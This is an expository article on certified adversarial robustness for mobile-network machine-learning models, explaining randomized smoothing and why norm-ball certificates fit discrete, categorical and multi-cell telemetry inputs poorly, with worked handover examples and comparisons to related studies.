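# Certified robustness for mobile-network models with discrete and multi-cell inputs

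## Mobile-network models, their inputs and robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same, or within stated limits, for every input in a defined set around the one the model received. Researchers developed most of the theory on image classifiers, whose inputs are pixel brightnesses. Models that help run mobile networks instead take signal strengths rounded to whole numbers, event counters, on/off flags and labels, often from several transmitters at once, so proof techniques built for pixels do not necessarily apply to them.

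### Cells, handover and telemetry

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones and other terminals to the operator's core network over the air. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) traces its classic design from the first mobile networks onward. In that design, a base station consists of antennas, a radio unit and a baseband unit that processes the signal. A base station usually transmits in several directions, or sectors, and the area and radio resources of one sector make up a cell. The standards call a phone or other terminal "user equipment", or more plainly, a user device. The cell that a device is using is its serving cell, and the other cells within range are its neighbours.

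When a moving device leaves its serving cell, handover transfers its connection to another cell. The serving base station normally executes the handover, but *3 Definitions, abbreviations and measurement family*, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, also provides for a "conditional handover", which the device executes itself. To support handover decisions, the network tells each device what to measure and whether to report periodically or when some event occurs. According to itecspec's *5.5 Measurements*, the report lists quantities for each cell, up to a maximum number of cells. The most familiar quantity is reference signal received power (RSRP), the strength at which the device receives a cell's reference signal.

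Cells also keep standard counters, such as the number of handovers requested and the number that succeeded (3GPP, 2025). The measurements and counters sent to the network's controllers are together called telemetry.

Learned models turn telemetry into decisions. Some choose which cell serves each device, either to keep a moving device connected (handover) or to spread the load across cells (traffic steering). Others predict how much traffic a cell will carry (capacity forecasting), set how strongly transmitters send (power control), or detect signals that disturb a cell's own (interference detection). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers mobility, traffic steering and interference in its survey of applications of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward.

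Many of these models are meant for O-RAN, an architecture with open interfaces that lets third-party applications control the radio access network. According to *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025), applications called xApps run on the near-real-time controller and work on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, rApps run on a slower controller and take more than a second, and an extension of the architecture adds dApps for anything below 10 milliseconds.

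The xApp that Soundrarajan and colleagues study is a fair example of such a model. Every 250 milliseconds it issues a new configuration for three slices, which are shares of the network reserved for different kinds of service. It reads each user's bitrate, number of packets sent and number of bytes waiting in the downlink buffer. It then chooses how many blocks of radio resource each slice gets and which of three scheduling rules applies to the slice's users. Its outputs are discrete, as are two of its three inputs, the packet and byte counts.

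### What the models read

Every entry in a telemetry vector is a number, but the entries differ in which changes are possible and what a change of a given size means.

A category is a label without order. Frequency bands have codes such as those in 3GPP's *Introduction of NR bands n31 and n72*, but the numerical difference between 31 and 72 has no meaning. A binary flag has only two values, so it cannot change by a small amount. Each 5G cell broadcasts a flag named cellBarred, which is either "barred" or "not barred" under *User Equipment (UE) procedures in Idle mode and in RRC Inactive state* (2026), from ETSI, the European standards institute that republishes 3GPP's texts. If the flag is "barred", an ordinary phone must not select the cell, even for an emergency call, and may have to exclude it as a candidate for 300 seconds.

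Counts are whole numbers with no fixed upper limit, such as the number of packets whose delay fell within a given range, from itecspec's *5.1.1 Performance measurements valid for all gNB deployment scenarios*. Integer-coded measurements are also whole numbers, but they represent a continuous physical quantity, and RSRP is the main example. A 5G phone reports the power it measured as an index from 0 to 127, with one step per decibel, as telecomHall's *RSRP Threshold Mapping in 5G NR and LTE* explains. LTE, the previous generation, uses 0 to 97 with a different offset, so the same index stands for a different power. Convention sets the scale of a code. For example, itecspec's *5.1.3 Performance measurements valid for split gNB deployment scenario* stores a packet loss rate multiplied by one million, so one step is one lost packet in a million. Other inputs are truly continuous, such as the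 bitrate in megabits per second that Soundrarajan and colleagues' xApp reads.

A model also needs data from more than one cell. A handover decision compares the serving cell's signal with its neighbours' signals, and must also account for capacity, because a strong neighbour with no free capacity is a poor target. Interference in a cell comes largely from transmissions in the surrounding cells. Under ETSI's 2018 requirements, a 5G device must be able to measure at least four LTE cells on each of up to seven carrier frequencies, which makes 28 neighbours before counting any 5G cells. The number of cells that appear varies from moment to moment, so Lu and colleagues discuss model designs that accept a changing set, including graph neural networks, which treat cells or devices as linked nodes. The input to one decision is then a collection of groups, each holding one cell's labels, flags, counts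 and measurements.

### Adversarial examples, norm balls and certificates

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. The standard examples are photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that for an image a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too small for the human eye to see that makes the network assign the image to another class. Developers have tried many defences, and the most successful has been to train the network on adversarial examples. Testing a defence against one attack doesn't show that it will withstand others, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

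A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. It needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do, and that statement is the perturbation set: all the altered inputs against which the guarantee holds. The usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all points within a distance $r$ of the observed input. If $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$ is the change to an input with $d$ entries, the two common ways to measure its size are

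$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry. If an attacker raises the RSRP of one cell by 3 dB and lowers that of another by 4 dB, the change has an L2 size of 5 dB and an L-infinity size of 4 dB.

An L2 bound lets the attacker make a large change in one place or small changes in many. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. At radius 1.0, measured after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. The certified radius at a given input is the largest radius for which a certificate holds there.

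### Two routes to a certificate

Verification starts from the network's weights. Exact methods translate the network and the perturbation set into a system of logical or linear constraints, and a solver then determines whether any permitted change alters the output. Conservative methods need less computation. One family computes an outer bound at each layer on the values that a permitted change could produce. If the winning class still has the highest score in the worst case at the last layer, the certificate holds. Because the bounds are loose, such a method may fail to certify an input that is safe. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that conservative methods that examine a network around one particular input had not scaled to networks suitable for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand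 classes. Soundrarajan and colleagues, writing about mobile networks in 2025, still consider poor scaling the main weakness of solver-based verification.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the majority output. Intuitively, the random changes are much larger than an attacker's small, carefully aimed change and mask its effect. The method uses only the original model's outputs, not its weights, so that model can have any architecture and size. But the guarantee holds with a stated confidence and applies only to the smoothed model, so an operator who wants the guarantee must deploy the smoothed model in place of the original.

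Smoothing in the form that later work uses dates from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used noise to build a provable defence, with mathematics borrowed from data privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved the bound. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the method can justify, which is larger than either earlier guarantee.

### The Gaussian radius

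Let $f$ be the original model and $x$ the observed input. The smoothed model $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise has the same strength $\sigma$ for every entry of the input. Suppose the leading class wins with probability at least $p$, where $p > 1/2$. We want to know whether it keeps its majority when an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$.

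Nothing is known about $f$ apart from $p$, so the proof has to cover the least favourable $f$ that fits this one fact. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows what that $f$ looks like. It cuts the input space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and it gives the leading class on the near side and another class on the far side. For the leading class to have probability $p$ at $x$, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on that curve below which a share $p$ of the probability lies. The attacker's move carries the centre of the noise towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, and the probability of the leading class falls to

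$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half exactly as long as the expression in the brackets is positive. So the output cannot change for any $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

No formula can certify a larger radius from the same information, because for any change larger than $R$, some $f$ with a flat boundary fits $p$ and switches class. Real networks are usually less fragile than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images and within twice the radius for 53%.

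Nobody can compute a neural network's majority probability exactly, so $p$ has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to pick the likely majority class. They then run 100,000 new copies, count how often that class appears and set $p$ to the lower confidence bound on its probability at 99.9% confidence. The procedure therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that does not hold.

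The following example is invented, and the paper's experiments do not cover mobile networks. A handover model takes as input the RSRP of two cells in decibels, treated here as continuous, and the noise has $\sigma = 4$ dB. The model outputs "stay" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The lower confidence bound is $p \approx 0.989$, and since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989) \approx 2.29$, the radius is $R \approx 4 \times 2.29 \approx 9.2$ dB. An attacker could shift one cell's RSRP by 9 dB, or both by 6 dB, and the smoothed model would still output "stay". If the model output "stay" for only 60,000 copies, $p$ would drop to about 0.595 and the radius to just under 1 dB.

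The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the model gives the same output for all 100,000 copies, the confidence bound stays slightly below 1 and the radius reaches only about $3.8\sigma$, or 15 dB here. Adding samples raises this limit very slowly, and 100,000 model runs per input is already a lot for an xApp that has about a second to run them.

### Certified accuracy and abstention

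If the lower bound $p$ is one half or less, the procedure abstains and returns neither a class nor a radius. In the handover example, this would happen with 50,300 votes for "stay", because the majority is too small to be statistically safe. Abstention can also occur in ordinary prediction, where Cohen and colleagues use far fewer copies. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie. This is a nuisance for an image classifier, but a network controller must still do something with the device, so it would need a fallback rule, which the certificate does not cover.

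Certified models are usually scored by certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Abstentions count as failures. On ImageNet, with the best noise level $\sigma$ chosen for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The best $\sigma$ rises from 0.25 at radius 0.5 to 1.00 at radius 3.0, and the smoothed model's accuracy without an attacker falls from 67% to 44%.

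More noise makes larger certified radii possible, but it also erases information the model needs, so accuracy falls even without an attack. A network trained only on clean images cannot recognise noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images at the same strength as the noise used for certification.

The noise distribution determines which set of perturbations the guarantee covers. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only an L2 ball, so researchers tried other distributions for other perturbation sets, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes. An L2 ball is a tolerable approximation of "looks the same" for photographs, but it is much harder to justify for an input that contains a band label, a barring flag and the RSRP codes of several cells.

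## Why norm balls fit discrete and multi-cell inputs badly

### What the IMDEA Networks primer says

*Toward Native Explainable and Robust AI in 6G Networks* (Fiandrino, Attanasio and colleagues, 2022), a primer from the research institute IMDEA Networks, argues that the available verification tools suit simple neural networks and that researchers have tested them only on popular image datasets. It concludes that the tools "require a significant extension" before they can handle the complex architectures common in mobile networking.

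That objection is about architectures. The primer does not mention norm balls, discrete features or inputs from several cells, and its case study applies explanation methods to a model that forecasts traffic from one continuous series. Fiandrino and colleagues do note there, in a separate point on attacks, that existing methods for attacking time-series models ignore the limits of mobile-network data. A base station's traffic load cannot be negative, and lowering the observed load by jamming would require an attacker to know exactly when devices transmit and how the radio channels vary. A norm ball around the input from a lightly loaded cell also contains negative loads, which is a small example of the wider problem that norm balls can include impossible inputs.

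Two later works on mobile networks leave that problem open. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues chose a lighter check for their slicing xApp. They trained a decision tree to infer a user's slice from the user's traffic, so that a mismatch can signal odd behaviour. The tree was right for 82% of samples with one version of the xApp and 91% with another. It is fast enough to run beside the xApp but gives no guarantees about altered inputs. Lu and colleagues report that direct verification of neural xApps is still less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour.

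### A handover model that reads seven cells

A hypothetical handover model illustrates the difficulty. It takes five inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of seven cells (the serving cell and six neighbours), and outputs the cell that the device should use.

| Input | Possible values | Coding | Smallest possible change (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency band | four labels | four entries, a single 1 and three 0s | 1.41 |
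| Barring flag | not barred, barred | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Antenna tilt | eleven steps | 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 0.1 |
| RSRP code | 0 to 127 | code divided by 127 | 0.008 |
| Load | share of capacity in use | 0 to 1 | none |

The band is one-hot encoded. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against models of tabular data, explains that neural networks often use this encoding because it keeps categories apart without imposing an arbitrary order on them. Each cell takes up eight entries, so the whole input has 56, of which 21 are for tilt, RSRP and load.

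### Too small for a flag, too large for signal strength

The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that every certificate depends on what counts as a small change, and so on how distance between inputs is measured. In the example, a band change turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so its L2 size is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Flipping a barring flag has size 1. If the certified radius at some input is 0.5, the ball contains neither change, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who marks the best neighbour as barred.

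The same radius of 0.5 is very large for signal strength. It allows a shift of 63 dB in one cell's RSRP, or of 24 dB in all seven at once, since $\sqrt{7} \times 24/127 \approx 0.5$. In most situations a good handover model ought to change its answer when the serving cell's signal falls by 63 dB, so a model certified at this radius is probably not sensitive enough to signal strength. *Lipschitz Thinking* makes the general point that certification shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Shrinking the radius to a reasonable 3 dB, or 0.024, fixes this problem but makes the ball too small to include even one step of tilt.

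A similar problem arises with network traffic. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certifies language models that classify traffic as normal or an attack, adding noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set. One of the three datasets has 14 such features, including five TCP flags, which are on/off bits in a packet's header. Flipping a flag moves the input a distance of 1. The main results use L2 radii of only 0.05 to 0.15 on normalized features, and even the median certified radii on two of the datasets, about 0.45 to 0.96, are smaller than 1.

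Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker within the budget cannot flip one. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget, and Li lists flags among the features an attacker controls directly. Li leaves a rigorous certificate for mixed features to future work.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A ball large enough to include a real band change also includes inputs that no network could produce. The distances below are measured from a cell on the first band, coded (1, 0, 0, 0).

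| Altered band entries | Meaning | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | half in each of two bands | 0.71 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | no band | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | two bands at once | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | the second band | 1.41 |

All three impossible inputs are closer than the nearest possible one. The problem is worse under L-infinity, where a band change and a flag flip each have size 1, the full width of the scale. The smallest L-infinity ball that contains either change therefore contains every input the model could receive, and a certificate for that ball would hold only for a model that always gives the same answer.

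A single norm also fixes how much one kind of change counts relative to another. In L2, one flag flip uses as much of the budget as moving one cell's RSRP by 127 dB. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting dilemma for attacks on tabular models. A category change adds a large, fixed amount to the L2 distance, while a much smaller numerical change may fool the model just as well, so a designer must either rule out most category changes or permit huge numerical ones. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that merging the two kinds of change into one norm misses their worst combination, and they keep separate budgets instead. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and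 Günnemann (2020), who work mainly on graphs, go further and call L1, L2 and L-infinity balls "not suited for the discrete data domain", though they assume this and do not test it.

Results on network-intrusion data show how much impossible inputs can distort a robustness test. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree-based classifier that read two numerical and two categorical features. They counted an input as invalid if a one-hot entry was neither 0 nor 1, or if a feature had two active categories or none. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it raised some entries that should have been 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739. After a penalty for unrealistic inputs, the 81.8% fell to 0.12%. When they repaired the altered inputs to make them valid, the same attack changed 42.9% of predictions,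 and another attack that respected the constraints changed 89.2%.

These attacks had no fixed radius, so the numbers do not measure what a norm ball of a given size contains. They do show that searching through impossible inputs is a poor way to find weaknesses on possible ones. The classifier had serious weaknesses on valid data, but the image-style attack, once penalized, barely revealed them.

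### Distances that depend on the coding

The distance between two bands depends on how the engineer encodes them. If the bands are n1, n3, n28 and n78, the engineer could replace the one-hot entries with a single number and add a lookup step before the network to convert that number back to one-hot form. Every real input would still produce the same handover decision, but the distances between bands would change.

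| Coding of the band | n1 to n3 | n1 to n78 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Place in the list, scaled to 0–1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Band number, scaled to 0–1 | 0.03 | 1 |

With one-hot encoding, a ball of radius 0.5 contains no band change. If bands are encoded by their place in the list, it contains a change to the next band up or down. If they are encoded by band number, it contains any change among n1, n3 and n28 but none to or from n78. Nothing about radio or the attacker explains these differences, and an attacker who can rewrite the band field can write n78 as easily as n3.

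One of Li's traffic datasets, for example, codes the protocol (three values) and the service (66 values) as integers scaled to 0–1. Neighbouring protocols are therefore 0.5 apart and neighbouring services about 0.015 apart. A certificate with a radius of 0.15 covers a change to any of the nine nearest services on either side in the numbering but no change of protocol, so what it protects against depends on how many categories each feature has.

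Ordered measurements have the same problem to a lesser degree. The RSRP codes of 5G and LTE have different ranges, so if each code is scaled by its own range, a 10 dB drop measures 0.079 in 5G and 0.103 in LTE. Counting changed entries also depends on the encoding, because a band change alters two one-hot entries but only one integer. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, found that one-hot coding strongly affects how many features an attack appears to change. Counting changed features, with the four band entries treated as one feature, would remove that particular dependence.

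### One altered cell among seven

So far each failure has involved single features. Data from several cells add another, because an attacker or a fault may corrupt everything about one cell and leave the other six untouched. In the worst case, such a rewrite changes the band, flips the flag and moves tilt, RSRP and load from one end of the scale to the other. Its L2 size is

$$\sqrt{2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45.$$

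A ball of that radius allows far more than rewriting one cell. Spread evenly over the 21 tilt, RSRP and load entries, the same budget moves each by $\sqrt{6/21} \approx 0.53$, although an entry near the middle of its scale reaches the end slightly sooner. That is up to 67 dB of RSRP, five steps of tilt and about half of total capacity, in all seven cells at once. The budget could instead flip the barring flags of six cells or move three cells to other bands. No useful handover model could keep its output under all these changes, so a certificate at radius 2.45 is unattainable for reasons unrelated to one bad cell. A limit on the number of altered cells would directly describe an attacker who rewrites one cell.

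Gaussian smoothing runs into its sampling limit even earlier. For $n$ unanimous copies and confidence $1-\alpha$, Cohen and colleagues give that limit as

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, $\alpha^{1/n}$ is about 0.99993 and $R_{\max} \approx 0.5 \times 3.81 \approx 1.9$, which is less than 2.45. It is too small even in the most favourable case, where the cell's tilt, RSRP and load all start in the middle of the scale. Each can then move by only 0.5, but the worst rewrite still has size $\sqrt{3 + 3 \times 0.25} \approx 1.94$. At these settings, no input to the example model can be certified against the arbitrary rewriting of one cell, however stable the model is.

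Certifying a radius of 2.45 at the same noise level would take about 14 million copies with unanimous predictions. Stronger noise raises the limit faster than more copies do, and $\sigma = 0.65$ would be enough in theory. But that noise pushes each flag past the midpoint between 0 and 1 in 22% of copies, so with seven flags, most copies would have at least one cell whose flag is closer to the wrong value.

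*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mismatch for graphs and images, where an input consists of many entities, such as the users in a social network or the pixels in a picture. An attacker typically controls only some of the users but may change their data drastically. Earlier smoothing methods either added noise to the whole input or blanked out entire entities, and Scholten and colleagues argue that both give up more accuracy or robustness than necessary against such an attacker. A cell with its group of measurements resembles one of these entities, although the paper includes no tests on mobile-network data.

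### How much the choice of features matters

A study of malware detection gives a sense of how strongly the perturbed features affect a certification result. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, trained small neural networks to tell malicious software from harmless software. The networks read 2,381 features of each file, including measurements, counts, binary flags and a large number of hashed categories. The researchers then ran verification tools on 100 files, allowing each selected feature to move by a fixed percentage of its own range. For the smallest network, the numbers of files verified as robust were:

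| Largest change to each feature | All features | Discrete and continuous features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of range | 94 | 98 |
| 0.05% of range | 61 | 98 |
| 0.1% of range | 19 | 96 |

"Discrete" here means counts and similar quantities, not flags or categories. Two larger networks followed the same pattern. At 0.1%, the tools verified 26 to 34 files with all features perturbed, and 99 or 100 with the restricted set. The smallest network has no hidden layer to approximate, so loose bounds cannot explain its drop, and both tools returned identical counts.

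Robinette and colleagues say that a change of 0.1% to a binary feature is not meaningful, since a file either has a debug section or does not. Part of the gap between 19 and 96 may come simply from perturbing sixty times as many features, so the comparison cannot show that impossible fractional values cause all of it. The restricted set contains only 39 features by the study's own breakdown, and any proof that covers all 2,381 also covers those 39, so the restricted result could not have been the lower one.

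The 96% holds only if the attacker leaves every flag and category unchanged, so it is not a better security guarantee either. A small norm ball leaves the same gap in the handover example. An operator who saw only the percentage could mistake a narrower guarantee for a more robust model.

### When a loose certificate is still useful

A norm ball can include impossible inputs and still give a valid certificate, provided it contains everything the attacker can do. Li makes this argument about traffic features that depend on each other, such as the average and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. The ball contains combinations of the two that no traffic could have, so the certificate may be too cautious, but it remains valid. Conservative verification uses the same logic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an approximation of a network's internal values may add values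 that no real input produces, but must include every value that a real input does produce.

The reply works for measurement error. Suppose an operator wants protection against errors of up to 3 dB in the RSRP of all seven cells. The largest such error has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{7} \times 3/127 \approx 0.063$, so a certificate at radius 0.07 covers all of them. The ball also contains impossible inputs, such as fractional RSRP codes, slightly negative loads and a barring flag of 0.05, but they don't weaken a certificate that has already been proved.

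Gaussian smoothing can also certify robustness to a discrete change. A certified radius just above 1.41 protects against any single band change, and smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ can reach it if the model gives the same output on nearly 99.8% of the noisy copies. In about 70% of those copies, the noise pushes at least one of the seven barring flags past its midpoint, so a model whose output depends heavily on barring will rarely be that consistent. The exceptions are likely to be easy cases, such as when the serving cell is far stronger than any neighbour.

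Soundness does not help when the attack lies outside the ball. A certificate at radius 0.5 is sound but does not cover a flipped flag. Soundness is also of little help when certification fails, because the failure may come from a real weakness, from an impossible cell that is half in one band and half in another, or from a genuine 60 dB change after which the model ought to choose differently. In the last case the model is behaving well, but only a guarantee about the effect on the network, rather than about an unchanged output, could reflect that.

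## Keeping the norm ball and fitting it to the features

One reason to keep the norm ball is that its mathematics already works well for models of any design. Several of the faults in the handover example came from giving every feature the same noise and measuring every change on the same scale, and a designer can adjust both. The norm ball needs no modification for raw radio signals.

### Where distance means power

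A modulation classifier identifies the scheme a transmitter used to encode bits in a received radio signal. Its input is a short run of samples. Each sample is a pair of real numbers, called I and Q, which together give the signal's amplitude and phase at one instant. In RadioML 2016, the usual benchmark, an input has 128 pairs and the classifier chooses among eleven schemes.

An attacker can't edit these numbers directly but can transmit a signal of their own. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

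$$r = H_t x + H_a \delta + n,$$

where $x$ is the legitimate transmission, $\delta$ the attacker's and $n$ background noise. The matrices $H_t$ and $H_a$ describe how each signal weakens and shifts in phase on its way to the receiver. The squared L2 size of a signal is its energy, so the limit $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P_{\max}$ is a power budget.

The certified radius therefore corresponds to a limit on the attacker's transmit energy. Suppose the path from the attacker multiplies the amplitude of each sample by at most $h$. The disturbance that arrives then has an L2 size of at most $h\|\delta\|_2$, so a certificate with radius $R$ holds against every attacker who transmits less energy than $R^2/h^2$. Any small waveform can be added to a signal, so the ball contains no impossible inputs like those in the handover model.

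Kim and colleagues build a smoothing defence on this basis. They train the classifier on noisy signals, then classify 20 noisy copies of each received signal with $\sigma = 0.001$ and abstain unless the majority is statistically significant. They illustrate it with two signals that use QAM64, a scheme with 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. An attack had made the first look like the simpler QAM16. The classifier labelled 14 copies QAM64 and six QAM16, and abstained because the split was too close. It labelled all 20 copies of the second signal correctly. This test establishes which class has the majority, but not how far an attacker would have to move the signal to change that class. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, 20 unanimous copies at 95% confidence support a radius of only about $1.1\sigma$, or 0.0011.

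Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, add a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies. They had noticed that the benchmark's clean signals concentrate their energy at low frequencies, while common attacks spread theirs widely. The filter can go in either of two places:

- If it comes after the noise, it simply becomes part of the model under smoothing, and the Gaussian radius applies unchanged.
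- If it comes before the noise, the radius becomes $R/L$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the difference between two signals. A filter that amplifies no frequency has $L \le 1$, so the division costs nothing.

With a low cut-off, the filter removed 1.94 dB from the clean signals on average and 2.47 dB from the attacks. It did badly on one scheme, single-sideband AM, where the signal lost 9.79 dB and the attack only 2.99 dB. Zhang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than with ordinary smoothing. The proof does not account for the energy that the filter removes from typical attacks, because an attacker could put all their power into the frequencies that pass through. If $L = 1$, any gain in certified radius has to come from more consistent predictions under noise.

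Neither paper tests a model that runs a mobile network. The closest match would be an interference detector that reads raw I and Q samples. For a handover model that reads RSRP, the norm ball would not keep that physical meaning, because RSRP is logarithmic. Raising RSRP by 10 dB takes 0.09 picowatts of extra received power from −110 dBm but 90 picowatts from −80 dBm, a thousand times more, even though the model's input changes by the same amount.

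### Noise of a different strength for each feature

Most telemetry has no common physical unit, so the next best option is to choose a suitable scale for each feature. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that analyse network traffic, whose features include durations, packet counts and packet sizes. Ordinary smoothing gives all of these the same radius, so a radius small enough for the most sensitive feature is needlessly small for the others.

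The simpler version of BARS multiplies standard Gaussian noise by a separate weight $w_i$ for each feature. If we divide every feature by its weight, the noise becomes equal in all directions again, and the usual proof applies to the rescaled input. In the original units, the output cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The ball has become an ellipsoid, which reaches $w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ along feature $i$ if nothing else changes.

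This partly fixes the handover model. With equal noise on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, a flipped barring flag used as much of the budget as a 127 dB change in RSRP. Suppose the engineer instead sets the noise to 0.5 for the flag and 4 dB for RSRP, and the leading output has $p = 0.989$, so that $\Phi^{-1}(p) \approx 2.29$. Flipping one flag contributes $(1/0.5)^2 = 4$ to the sum under the root, which must stay below $2.29^2 \approx 5.24$. The remaining 1.24 allows an RSRP change of up to $4\sqrt{1.24} \approx 4.5$ dB, so a single certificate covers a flipped flag together with a plausible signal error. However, noise of 0.5 pushes the flag past its midpoint in 16% of copies, and the model must still give the same answer in nearly 99% of all copies. This is possible only if the flag hardly affects the decision.

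BARS learns the weights from training data in two stages. The first sets their proportions while leaving the traffic model fixed. It adjusts the weights so that noisy copies the model gets wrong move back towards the correct region and copies it gets right move out towards the boundary. A further term favours large weights, so that no feature gets a needlessly small one. The second stage multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which starts at zero and changes in whichever direction raises the average certified radius.

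Wang and colleagues tested the method on three systems: Kitsune, which flags traffic unlike the normal traffic it learned from; CADE, which detects new kinds of traffic; and ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes. They averaged the radius over all features and test inputs, counting wrong predictions as zero. These are three of their ten test cases:

| System and test case | Equal noise | Separate Gaussian noise per feature |
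|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai dataset | 0.195 | 0.341 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.0043 | 0.0167 |
| ACID, distributed denial of service | 0.141 | 0.162 |

Across the ten cases, the gain ranges from 15% to nearly fourfold, and certification takes almost no extra time. For the Mirai data, it took 13.8 seconds instead of 13.2.

But the average radius can overstate robustness. If a feature has no effect on the model's output, noise on it never changes a vote, so its radius can grow without limit and raise the average. The ellipsoid may also be narrower than the old ball in the direction an attacker would choose. An operator therefore needs the radius for each feature, which BARS computes.

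A more general version of BARS replaces the Gaussian with other symmetric distributions. Its reported averages are even larger in nearly every case, but they overstate what its theorem guarantees. The theorem compares the vote at $x$ under the learned noise with the vote at $x+\delta$ under a different noise, whose distribution depends on $\delta$. An operator who receives an altered input does not know $\delta$ and would add the usual noise, so the theorem does not cover the resulting vote. The Gaussian version avoids this problem because the two noises are identical. However, even its guarantee requires the altered input to receive the same noise as the original, and BARS learns separate noise for each class of traffic.

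The radii can be useful without a proof. Wang and colleagues altered botnet traffic so that ACID would classify it as harmless, then flagged every input whose radius fell below a threshold. With the general version of BARS, this caught all the altered samples, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. With equal noise, it caught 84%, and 69% of the alarms were correct. They did not try to keep the radius high when altering the traffic, as a better-informed attacker might.

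### Noise only where the attacker has control

Li's Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing chooses which features receive noise based on what a remote attacker can control, rather than on the model. It sorts the features of a network connection into three groups. The attacker sets features in the first group directly, such as the destination port and the sizes of outgoing packets. Features in the second, such as traffic rates, respond to sustained behaviour, and those in the third depend on the remote server or the network. Only the first group, $D$, receives noise.

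The theorem is short. Suppose the leading class has probability $p > 1/2$ when Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ affects only the features in $D$. Then the output stays the same for every change $\delta$ that leaves all other features exactly as they were and satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This follows because, with the other features fixed, the model is a function of $D$ alone, and Cohen and colleagues' argument applies unchanged.

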